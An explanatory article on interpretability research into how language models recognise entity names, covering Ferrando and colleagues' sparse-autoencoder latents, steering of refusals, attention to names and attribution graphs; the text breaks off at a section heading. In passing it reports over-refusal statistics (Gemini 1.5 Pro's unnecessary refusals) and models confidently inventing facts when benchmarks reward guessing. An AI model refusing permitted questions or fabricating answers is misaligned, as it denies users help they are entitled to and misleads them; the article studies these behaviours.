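# Entity recognition inside language models: whether a signal of familiarity is knowledge of what one knows

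## How a language model recalls facts and declines to answer

A large language model continues a text by computing a probability for every possible next piece, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. It can answer factual questions because its training text contained many facts, but it can also state falsehoods just as fluently, which researchers call hallucination. In research on these models, entity recognition means that when a model reads the name of a person, film, city or song, some of the numbers it computes internally depend on whether it can recall facts about that entity. (The term also has an older, unrelated use, for software that finds names in documents.) Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in Google's Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?* and suggested that it might be a form of self-knowledge.

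Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it correctly answered basketball. When they asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name with no famous bearer, it apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. When they removed the conversation formatting and gave the model only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball and a short definition of the game. So a model may either decline or make something up when given the same unknown name.

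### Tokens, layers and directions

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea can become four tokens: Piet, ro, Men, nea. Each token starts as a list of numbers, which the model updates in a series of layers. Gemma 2 2B, a model of about two billion parameters that is used repeatedly in this research, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers for each token, according to *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team.

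Every layer has two parts. The attention heads (eight per layer in Gemma 2 2B) move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the list; each adds something to it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the list for token $i$ after layer $\ell$ as

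$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention heads and $m$ the output of the MLP. This running total is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the total for the prompt's last token into probabilities for the next one.

The individual numbers in an activation seldom mean much by themselves, so researchers look for directions. A direction is a vector $d$ in the same space as the residual stream, and the product $x \cdot d$ measures how far an activation $x$ points along it. If that product is high for names the model has facts about and low for other names, the direction separates the two groups. Researchers often look for such a separation by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts a label, such as whether the model will answer correctly. Probes are usually scored by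 AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

### The recall circuit

The standard account of how a model retrieves a fact comes from Geva and colleagues. They gave two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by". Each prompt contains a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (ownership), and the model has to supply the attribute (Apple). The researchers then disabled parts of the computation and measured the effect on the models' answers.

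In the early layers, the model gathers information about the subject on the last token of its name, the only one that can attend to all the others. Geva and colleagues projected the residual stream at that token onto the vocabulary at each layer, took the fifty tokens ranked highest, and checked how many also occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the later layers, close to half did. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included football, NFL and quarterback. Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention output instead reduced it by less than 30%.

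Information about the relation reaches the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, separately from information about the subject. Blocking that token's attention to the words outside the subject cut the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%. Blocking its attention to the subject, in somewhat later layers, cut it by up to 60%. In those later layers, attention heads pick the requested attribute out of the enriched representation of the subject and move it to the end of the prompt. For 68.2% of queries in GPT-2, the attention output of at least one layer ranked the final answer above every other token. At the subject's token, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so the heads do a lot of selecting.

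Ferrando and colleagues found a similar circuit in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where early attention heads merge a name into its last token and later heads carry its attributes to the end of the prompt. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models. GPT and LLaMA fit the account, but in the Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model distilled into a Qwen one, early attention layers contributed more than the MLPs did. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied facts that change over time, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The year changed what the model stored on the last token of the name, but the last token of the prompt also drew on the year directly, and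 most queries used both routes. Although the details vary, the last token of the name is central in all these studies, and it is also where Ferrando and colleagues looked for a mark of recognition.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes attention heads that extract the same attributes from a subject whichever attribute the prompt requires. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", such a head still extracts basketball. Part of the recall mechanism therefore responds to the name alone, so a strong response to a name does not guarantee that the model will recall the particular fact the prompt requires.

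Geva, Choe, Niwa and their colleagues all restricted their analysis to prompts that the model completed correctly. This makes sense for studying recall, but it leaves out the Batkin case, in which the model has nothing to recall. Ferrando and colleagues studied unknown names to fill that gap.

### Why models guess, and how they learn to decline

Developers build a model in two stages. Pretraining fits it to a very large body of text (2 trillion tokens for Gemma 2 2B) and produces a base model, which continues a text with whatever would probably come next. In ordinary prose, the words "plays the sport of" are usually followed by the name of a sport and hardly ever by an admission of ignorance, so a base model that writes "pickleball" is doing what it was trained to do.

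Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a theorem. Take a set $V$ of valid statements and a set $E$ of plausible errors, and imagine a test that mixes true statements from the training distribution half and half with random errors. Any base model can sit this test if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. The rate at which the model generates errors then obeys

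$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is its rate of mistakes on the test (the subscript stands for "is it valid") and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after pretraining. Birthdays show what this means. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, no pattern links names to dates, and a model that has not met the date cannot tell right from wrong. Hence it must generate wrong ones. For arbitrary facts of this kind the hallucination rate should be at least the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text, so if that share is 20%, one should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of them. A model could escape by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then be a very poor fit to the text.

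The theorem concerns telling a true birthday from a false one. Entity recognition requires telling a name that comes with many facts from a name that comes with none, which is a different and probably easier task. The theorem doesn't rule out a base model that can make this distinction and still guesses.

In the second stage, called post-training or fine-tuning, developers turn the base model into a chat model that answers users and follows instructions. For Gemma 2, they first trained on pairs of prompts and responses, most of the responses written by a larger model, and then applied reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on human preferences. The Gemma Team report that including data "that encourage better in-context attribution, hedging, and refusals to minimize hallucinations" improved factuality without making the model worse on other measures. Ferrando and colleagues point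 to this passage as evidence that developers deliberately trained the chat model to decline to answer.

Other pressures encourage models to guess. Kalai and colleagues observe that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank. A guess with a chance $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average and an abstention scores zero, so optimising a model for such benchmarks teaches it to guess when it doesn't know. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting a date only if the model knew it. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

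Fine-tuning data cannot list every name a model has no facts about. If the model also declines to answer about unfamiliar names that were not in the data, something inside it must already differ between names it can say something about and names it can't, and fine-tuning must have linked refusal to that difference. The difference could be anything that correlated with ignorance in the training examples, such as the rarity of a name, and need not be a record of what the model knows.

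Declining for lack of knowledge is different from refusing for safety. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, the model refused because it knew that the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Ferrando and colleagues use the term "knowledge refusal" only when the model's stated reason is a lack of information or database access rather than safety. They detect these cases by matching responses against a set of stock phrases. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) uses a broader definition that also includes responses that express uncertainty or dispute that the entity exists.

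*FactBench* (2024), a benchmark of factual accuracy, rejected stock phrases as an unreliable way to identify refusals and instead used GPT-4 Turbo to sort refusals into types, including lack of knowledge, safety concerns and fear of spreading misinformation. Of the unnecessary refusals by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, 49% came from perceived misinformation risks and 29% concerned ethical or legal queries. A raw count of refusals can therefore be a poor measure of what a model knows.

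### Sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe finds only what its trainer has thought to label. Sparse autoencoders start without labels. The motivation for them is that a model seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many unrelated ones. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns to rewrite an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary much larger than the residual stream is wide:

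$$x \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j + b$$

Each entry $j$ of the dictionary is a latent. It has a fixed direction $d_j$ and an activation $a_j(x)$, which changes from token to token and is zero most of the time; $b$ is a constant bias. In the version that Ferrando and colleagues used, the network computes each $a_j$ as a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$, and sets it to zero if it falls below a threshold learned for that latent. Training minimises

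$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a(x) \rVert_0$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\lVert a(x) \rVert_0$ counts the active latents. The second term is the sparsity penalty. Without it the network could reproduce $x$ with thousands of latents at once, none of which need mean anything. With it, each active latent has to earn its price $\lambda$, and many latents turn out to fire on one recognisable kind of text. People still have to work out which kind by looking at examples, and the reconstruction is never exact.

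Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public set that covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models. Its makers trained the autoencoders on the base models, using pretraining text, before the models had been trained to decline questions.

The equation also suggests an experiment. If $x$ is a sum of directions, raising the activation of one latent by $\alpha$ amounts to adding $\alpha$ times its direction to the residual stream:

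$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d$$

Researchers make this change, called steering, while the model runs, here at the last token of a name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction, and then check whether the model's answer changes. Unlike a probe, steering tests causes. If adding the direction $d$ turns answers into refusals, the later layers respond to $d$. Ferrando and colleagues chose $\alpha$ between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the whole residual stream vector at those layers, and compared the result with steering along random latents. With an addition that large, $d$ dominates what the next layer receives. Successful steering therefore shows what $d$ can do to the model, but learning what it does at the values that occur in ordinary use requires further evidence.

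### Knowledge or familiarity

With these tools, Ferrando and colleagues found latents that distinguish known from unknown names. Steering along these latents changed whether the chat model declined to answer, even though the dictionaries came from the base model. One interpretation is that the latents represent the model's own ability to recall facts, and that the model uses them to determine whether to answer. Ferrando and colleagues lean toward this interpretation but caution that such awareness may be specific to factual recall. A stronger claim would invoke the KK principle, the philosophical thesis that whoever knows something also knows that they know it.

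The signal could also be a cue of familiarity. Some names appear in text far more often than others, and a network trained on trillions of tokens would almost certainly carry traces of that difference. Such a cue would still produce sensible refusals much of the time, because a model tends to have more facts about names that appeared more often in its training data. But anyone with a search engine could tell Jordan from Batkin on the same basis, without access to the model, so the cue would be information about the names rather than the model's knowledge of what it knows. The example of the two Michaels can't show which explanation is right, because the famous one is also the one the model has facts about.

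## Directions that mark known and unknown names

To find a signal of recognition, Ferrando and colleagues tested what Gemma 2 could say about tens of thousands of names. They sorted the names by the model's answers rather than by fame, then searched the sparse autoencoders for latents whose activity matched the sorting.

### Sorting names by the model's answers

The names of 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs came from Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and works. Wikidata also supplied the correct answers: each player's birthplace, birth date and teams; each film's director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration and cast; each city's country, population, elevation and coordinates; and each song's artist, album, year and genre. The researchers turned each fact into a sentence for the base model to finish, such as "The movie 12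 Angry Men was directed by", and compared the completion with the database by fuzzy string matching, which tolerates small differences in the text.

An entity counts as known if the model gets at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it gets every attribute wrong. The researchers discarded entities with exactly one right answer. The labels therefore depend on the model, and a song could be labeled known for Gemma 2 9B but unknown for the 2B version.

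Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that this rule mislabels some names. A model can guess a film's genre and perhaps its year without knowing anything about the film. It can also know a good deal about a player and still miss the three attributes on the list. They wanted only a reasonable separation, which is probably enough for finding latents, since random labelling mistakes make a good latent look worse.

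Dropping the middle group is a more serious problem. A model that can give only one fact about a name has probably seen the name but knows little about what it refers to. Such names would help to distinguish familiarity from recall. Without them, the known entities are likely to be mostly famous and the unknown ones mostly obscure, so a latent that tracked only fame would separate the two groups well.

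### Picking one latent out of many thousands

The researchers split the entities into a training half, a validation tenth and a test set with the remaining 40%. They ran the model on the prompts and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. They then passed these activations through the sparse autoencoder for each layer and noted which latents were active, meaning above zero. For latent $j$ in layer $\ell$, let $f^{\text{known}}_{\ell,j}$ be the share of known entities on which it is active and $f^{\text{unknown}}_{\ell,j}$ the share of unknown ones. The separation score is the difference:

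$$s^{\text{known}}_{\ell,j} = f^{\text{known}}_{\ell,j} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{\ell,j}$$

A latent that fires on every known name and no unknown name scores 1, and a latent that fires equally often on both scores 0. Swapping the two terms gives a score for latents that mark unknown names. The score depends only on whether a latent fires, so a faint activation counts as much as a strong one.

A latent could score well because it responds to something particular to one kind of entity, such as the names of basketball stars. Ferrando and colleagues wanted latents that work for all four types $t$, so they computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs and judged each latent by its lowest score. The latent they selected is

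$$\underset{\ell,j}{\arg\max}\;\min_{t}\; s^{\text{known},\,t}_{\ell,j}$$

They also excluded any latent that fires on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, because a latent that fires on all kinds of text isn't specific to names.

The table below applies this rule to three latents, using numbers invented for illustration. Each cell gives the share of known entities on which the latent fires minus the share of unknown entities on which it fires.

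| Latent (invented) | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Lowest score | Fires on random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% − 5% = 0.90 | 88% − 8% = 0.80 | 30% − 20% = 0.10 | 78% − 8% = 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.4% |
| B | 70% − 15% = 0.55 | 65% − 15% = 0.50 | 60% − 15% = 0.45 | 62% − 12% = 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.6% |
| C | 99% − 39% = 0.60 | 98% − 38% = 0.60 | 97% − 42% = 0.55 | 96% − 38% = 0.58 | 0.55 | 12% |

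Latent A has the highest average score, but it hardly separates known cities from unknown ones. Latent C's lowest score is higher than that of the other two, but it fires on 12% of all text, so the rule excludes it. The rule selects latent B, which separates known from unknown names of every type, though never extremely well.

In Gemma 2 2B, the real separation scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. When each latent was scored by its lowest result across the four types, the best score in each layer rose similarly. The latents that work across all four types are therefore in the middle layers, while those in the early layers are weaker and more specialised. This fits the recall circuit, in which the early layers add information to the last token of a name before later heads read from it.

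The search selected latent 7957 in layer 13 for known entities and latent 11898 in layer 15 for unknown ones. A search over 26 layers, each with more than ten thousand latents, will find some that look good partly by luck, so performance on names not used in the selection is a fairer measure. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* reports that on 800 held-out entities, the known-entity latent reached an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown-entity latent 0.745. The second figure means that the unknown-entity latent has a higher value for an unknown name than for a known one about three times in four, which is well above chance but far from perfect separation.

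### What makes the latents fire

The unknown-entity latent fires on names that differ only slightly from famous ones. Ferrando and colleagues show it active on "Michael Joordan", the invented film title "20 Angry Men" and the invented Beatles song title "Turquoise Submarine", while the known-entity latent fires on the real versions. Every word in "20 Angry Men" is common, so the latent must respond to the combination of words and not just to rare ones. A person would read "Michael Joordan" as a typing error and think of Jordan, but the latent marks the name as unfamiliar even though the model has plenty of facts about Jordan.

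The researchers also tried the latents on forty sentences written by a language model. Half mentioned real things outside the four types, such as Dropbox, Walmart and the Sistine Chapel, and half mentioned made-up fantasy names such as "Quixium alloy" and the "Myroskian Sea". The researchers take the results as a sign that the latents are highly general, though the results are examples and don't measure a rate.

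A more systematic check used 283 songs released after August 2024, which Ferrando and colleagues give as the models' knowledge cutoff, so the models should have no facts about them. The unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B fired on 53% of the titles and the known-entity latent on 6%. The figures were 55% and 22% in Gemma 2 9B, and 76% and 13.4% in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-entity latent fired more often in all three models, as expected. But in Gemma 2 2B it did not fire on nearly half of the songs, and in Gemma 2 9B the known-entity latent fired on more than a fifth. Ferrando and colleagues allow that some of the titles may overlap with the pretraining data. New songs often reuse old titles or everyday phrases, and the latent responds only to the title.

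They also tested a simpler explanation, which they call the token likelihood hypothesis. The words of a famous title are easy to predict from one another. After "12 Angry", for example, a model assigns a high probability to "Men". The latents might therefore only reflect how predictable the latest token was. The researchers ran the models on ordinary web text and correlated each latent's activation with the probability the model had assigned to the token. For Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067 for the known-entity latent and zero for the unknown-entity latent. Tokens on which the unknown-entity latent fired tended to be only modestly less predictable than average.

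The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because both latents fire so rarely. The known-entity latent is active on 0.6% of tokens. If it were simply on or off, and the tokens it fired on were a full standard deviation more predictable than the rest, the correlation would be only $\sqrt{0.006 \times 0.994}$, or about 0.08. The measured 0.067 is close to that, so the known-entity latent may well favour predictable tokens. The test is more convincing for the unknown-entity latent. For both latents, the test does not measure how often the model met the whole name in training, which is what a familiarity cue would track.

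### Steering refusals

The results so far show only that the latents correlate with what the model can answer. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the latents also affect its behaviour, using the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They rewrote the prompts as questions ("Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?"), steered the model along each latent on 100 questions about unknown entities, and counted its knowledge refusals. As a control, they steered with ten randomly chosen latents from the same layer at the same strength.

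The unmodified model declined to answer some questions about each type of entity. With the unknown-entity latent added, it declined almost all the questions. When asked where LeBron James was born, it normally answered Akron, Ohio, but with the latent added it replied that it couldn't provide real-time information, including personal details like birthplaces.

Adding the known-entity latent had a much smaller effect, reducing refusals only slightly. In one example, the researchers asked for the birth date of Wilson Brown, a non-existent player. The unmodified model declined to answer, but the steered model called him a professional baseball player and gave the date as August 1, 1994. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that steering can make the model refuse questions about known entities and hallucinate about unknown ones. For Gemma 2 2B, the evidence for both claims is thin. The near-total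 refusal rate comes from questions about unknown entities, and for known ones the paper gives the LeBron James example but no rate. The evidence for hallucination is also limited because the drop in refusals was small.

The effect also depends on the steering strength. When asked about the player Leo Barnhorst, who is unknown to Gemma 2 2B, the model answered without steering that he was born in Berlin. At strengths of 200 and 300 it answered that it had no access to real-time information, and at 400 that it could find nothing about a player of that name. At 500 it described him as a professional soccer player. From 800 the answers began with stray characters and changed his name to Leo Barnhart. The strengths used in the main experiment, 400 to 550, are well above where refusals begin in this example and not far below where the text breaks down.

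*Does the Model Use the Feature?* repeats the experiment at a strength of 400 on 400 questions about unknown entities. The share of answers without substance rose from 33% to 79%. Both experiments show a large effect, though they aren't directly comparable, because the repeat used a language model to sort the answers and counted a broader range of them than matching stock phrases would. But in the repeat, setting the latent to values that occur on ordinary inputs changed almost nothing.

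Ferrando and colleagues also did the opposite of steering. Instead of adding the unknown-entity direction, they made it impossible for the model to write along it. Every attention head and MLP writes its output through a matrix $W$. If $d$ is the direction, written as a row vector of length one, the edit is

$$W \leftarrow W - W d^{\top} d$$

which subtracts from each row of $W$ the part that points along $d$ and leaves the rest. They applied it to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, a procedure called weight orthogonalisation. The edited model refused far less often. This is better evidence of a role in refusal than steering gives, because it removes something the model has and doesn't force in something foreign. But the edit acts at every layer and on every token, including the ones where the model composes its reply. It shows that refusals depend on this direction somewhere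 in the computation, and the place may not be the name.

### Attention to the name

The steered model could decline for a reason that has nothing to do with recall, for example because the added direction resembles whatever triggers an apology. Ferrando and colleagues looked for an effect on recall itself. They first located the relevant attention heads by activation patching, which works as follows. One runs the model on a prompt about a known entity and stores an activation. One then runs it on the same prompt with an unknown entity and replaces the activation at the same place with the stored one. Suppose the right answer for the known player is the Lakers and the model's answer for the unknown one is the Warriors. The measure is how much of the preference for Lakers over Warriors returns:

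$$\frac{\text{logit}_{\text{Lakers}-\text{Warriors}}(\text{unknown name, patched})}{\text{logit}_{\text{Lakers}-\text{Warriors}}(\text{known name})}$$

A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities, and the subscript denotes the difference between two logits. A value of 1 means that this single activation fully restores the preference.

In Gemma 2 2B, head 5 of layer 18 and head 3 of layer 20 are among the heads that matter for all four types. Both read from the last token of the name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the first promotes tokens such as Clippers and Raptors, and the second promotes NBA and basketball. For the song "Boombastic", they promote Jamaican and reggae.

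An attention head sets how much it reads from each earlier token by comparing a query, computed at the current token, with a key computed at the earlier one. Heads such as these two gave more attention to the last token of known names than to that of unknown names. Since the recognition latents are part of the residual stream at that token, they could influence its key. The researchers tested this by steering the name's last token. Adding the unknown-entity direction lowered later heads' attention to the name, even for known names, and adding the known-entity direction raised it. In the Gemma models, they used a strength of 100, about a quarter of the lowest strength in the refusal experiment.

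To test whether any push of the same size would have as large an effect, they compared each latent's effect with those of ten random latents on 100 prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity latent raised average attention significantly more than all ten random latents did, and the unknown-entity latent lowered it significantly more than nine of them did. The counts were seven and ten, respectively, in Llama 3.1 8B, and ten and one in Gemma 2 9B. The second-ranked unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 9B had a significantly larger effect than nine of the random latents.

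Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the directions play a crucial role in regulating attention, and thereby the extraction of attributes. The steering results support the claim about attention, at least at this steering strength. They support the claim about extraction only indirectly, because a head can attend less to a name and still pick up enough to answer. The conclusion does suggest how a single mechanism could be useful even in a base model that never declines to answer. With an unfamiliar name, the later heads would read less from it, and the model would complete the sentence from other cues, such as the sentence being about sport.

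### Asking the model whether it knows

The refusal experiments do not require the model to say anything about its own knowledge, so Ferrando and colleagues also asked it directly. They used the prompt "Are you sure you know the movie 12 Angry Men? Answer yes or no", substituting each entity's type and name. They then subtracted the logit of "No" from the logit of "Yes", so a positive difference means the model leans towards saying it knows the entity.

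When asked directly whether it knew an entity, the unmodified model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones, although it has a latent that separates known from unknown names fairly well. Steering with the unknown-entity latent weakened this lean for known names, and steering with the known-entity latent strengthened it for unknown ones, though Ferrando and colleagues describe the effect as slight. They saw a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B.

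Of all their experiments, this one comes closest to testing self-knowledge in the everyday sense, and it gives the weakest support. This may be because training encouraged the model to answer "Yes" to this sort of question whatever the internal signal, or because the signal affects attention and whether the model declines to answer but has little effect on what the model reports about itself. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

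### A latent for uncertain answers

The recognition latents activate on the name and concern the entity as a whole. Ferrando and colleagues also searched for a latent that predicts whether the model will get a particular question wrong. They used only chat models, because these can decline to answer, and removed every question the model declined, leaving correct answers and confident errors.

They read the activations after the whole question, at a token of the chat format that announces the model's reply, on the idea that the closing tokens gather information about the question. And because a correct answer may come with some uncertainty too, they compared how strongly a latent fires, not just whether it does. For each latent they computed the t-statistic, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread one would expect from sampling:

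$$t_{\ell,j} = \frac{\mu(a^{\text{correct}}_{\ell,j}) - \mu(a^{\text{error}}_{\ell,j})}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\sigma(a^{\text{correct}}_{\ell,j})^2}{n^{\text{correct}}} + \dfrac{\sigma(a^{\text{error}}_{\ell,j})^2}{n^{\text{error}}}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the latent's activation over correct or wrong answers, and $n$ is the number of answers. They again preferred latents that separated correct from wrong answers for every type of entity. They had no suitable sparse autoencoder for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so they ran the main test on Gemma 2B IT, an earlier chat model of similar size. This model refused almost every question about players, so they left that type out.

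The best latent, in layer 13 of 18, separated correct from wrong answers in the test set with an AUROC of 0.732. The researchers found similar latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. On a large body of web text, the smaller model's latent fires on passages about things nobody has disclosed or established, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation, the unannounced platforms for a card game's test release, and the condition of a patient that police had not revealed.

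Those passages are about gaps in what people know, not in what the model knows. The latent seems to represent missing information in general, and it is also more active before some of the model's errors. This would mean that the model represents its own ignorance much as it represents an unsolved case in the news. The latent is of limited use as a warning, though, and the model answered anyway in all of these cases.

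### Weaker effects in larger models, and the claim of self-knowledge

The main findings also held in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the effects were weaker. In both models, the latents that generalise best are in the middle layers, and steering towards "unknown" increased refusals. Llama 3.1 8B already declined most questions about unknown entities, so Ferrando and colleagues also measured refusals about known ones. Removing the unknown-entity direction from Llama's weights reduced refusals, but steering with its known-entity latent did not. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with the known-entity latent had reduced refusals only slightly, which may have been because the starting rate was low. That can't explain the result in Llama, which refused often before steering. Steering seems to increase refusals in these models more easily than it reduces them.

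In the abstract of the published paper, Ferrando and colleagues write that their findings suggest "that models might have self-knowledge: internal representations about their own capabilities". The abstract on the conference's website makes a stronger claim, that they show "that models can have self-knowledge". The body of the paper is more cautious and calls the directions potential encodings of a form of self-knowledge.

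The experiments support the cautious version. Steering and weight edits show that the latents affect refusals, but a simple detector of obscure names would give the same results if fine-tuning had connected it to refusals. The case for self-knowledge rests on the labels, which come from the model's own answers but also correlate with fame.

### Searches in other models and languages

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search on Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model more than ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B. The best sparse autoencoder latent, in layer 31, separated known from unknown entities across entity types with an AUROC of 0.814 and a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.731 to 0.898. The signal again peaked in the middle of the model. An ordinary probe on the next layer scored 0.887, a difference that Vicentino could not distinguish from chance. The recognition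 signal therefore seems to exist in a much larger model from a different family, but the sparse autoencoder gives no advantage in detecting it.

Vicentino also tested whether the latent could improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. According to the summary in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, steering with the latent alone did not improve calibration, and switching off several latents together made the model hallucinate more.

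In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder used a different dataset and a different sparse method to look for directions linked to confabulation, by which they mean inventing facts about unknown entities. They also found directions that changed the model's behaviour when they steered along them.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) got a different result with the same small Gemma chat model in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, a preprint from the company Alomana. They asked it 50 questions about invented entities ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and 50 about real ones. A latent in layer 22 fired on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, separating the two more cleanly than Ferrando and colleagues' latents did. When the researchers amplified this latent up to fifty times, the model refused no more often than before, and it answered two fewer questions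 about real entities correctly.

The two results are compatible. Layer 22 is close to the end of a 26-layer model, so a change there has few layers left to affect, and Galeone and colleagues boosted a different latent from the ones Ferrando and colleagues used. But Galeone and colleagues' result does show that a latent can mark unknown names almost perfectly without controlling refusal.

The questions in this set were also easy. The norm of the entity's embedding, the vector that represents a token before any layer has run, was enough to classify 83% of the entities correctly. An invented name like Norlandia can be recognized by its spelling, which may explain much of the perfect detection that Galeone and colleagues report. They answer that one attention head also separated common from obscure real entities, with an AUROC of 0.993, and that real names don't have invented spellings.

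Brzezinka's preprint *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) tested twelve chat models on 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians and 240 invented ones. Brzezinka chose the invented names so that the number of tokens in a name hardly helped to tell them from real ones. Two of the four model families, Bielik and PLLuM, were adapted to Polish, while Gemma-4 and Qwen3 were not. For each model, Brzezinka trained probes on the last token of a one-sentence question, without using a sparse autoencoder. The probes separated real from invented entities in all four families, and in the Polish-adapted models their scores also rose with an entity's popularity. The labels depend on whether the entity exists, not on the model's answers, so the experiment tests recognition rather than recall.

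Of the twelve models, only Gemma-4-12B declined questions without being told to. Qwen3-14B confidently made up answers to questions about obscure Polish entities, although its activations distinguished real names from fake ones. A model can evidently have the recognition signal without using it, which fits the idea that fine-tuning has to connect the signal to refusals.

Brzezinka added a familiarity direction to the residual stream of Gemma-4-12B at layer 30 only. Pushing the model towards "unfamiliar" raised its refusal rate for well-known entities from 24% to 100%. Pushing it towards "familiar" lowered its refusal rate for unknown ones from 73% to zero. The second effect is much stronger than any that Ferrando and colleagues got from a known-entity latent, but it was measured in one model on a smaller, earlier dataset, with 42 entities for each level of fame in each domain.

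Brzezinka also used the Polish data to test whether the signal depends on the language of the question. The test kept the names the same, changed the question from "Kim jest ...?" to "Who is ...?", and applied probes trained in one language to the other. The probes kept 96 to 101% of their AUROC in all six models, which shows that the signal doesn't depend on the wording around the name. Because the names were spelled the same in both languages, the test doesn't show whether a model would recognise the same person under a different spelling. The probes had also seen the same entities in training. On entities they hadn't seen, probes for the four Bielik models kept 98 to 100%, but those for the two Gemma-4 models kept only 74 to 93%, so some of the apparent transfer between languages in Gemma-4 came from the probe having seen those names before.

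## How recognising a name switches off a refusal

Ferrando and colleagues found directions that change how often a model declines to answer, but their experiments don't trace the steps that lead from a name to a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues tried to trace these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku and concluded that in a chat the model tends to refuse by default, and that recognising the name in a question removes this tendency. If they are right, the model can hallucinate about a person simply because it recognises the person's name.

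### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model gets from one prompt to one output token. Because a diagram of the model's own neurons would be nearly unreadable, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a dictionary, here with 30 million entries called features, but it learns to perform the MLPs' computation instead of just copying an activation.

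Swapping the transcoder in for the MLPs gives a replacement model that computes nearly the same thing in more readable steps. The match is never exact, so the researchers add the remaining differences back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They keep the original attention heads, but fix how much each head attends to each token at the amounts recorded when Claude read the prompt.

Each active feature then becomes a node in the graph, and each edge gives the positive or negative influence of one node on another. The researchers remove the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output. They label the remaining features by reading the texts that activate them, and group features with related meanings by hand. For example, on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals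 to promote "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers test it by changing the activations of features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". Some of these tests are weaker than they look, because the technique holds everything before a chosen layer at its altered value, which guarantees that the effects on features up to that layer agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

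### Refusing by default

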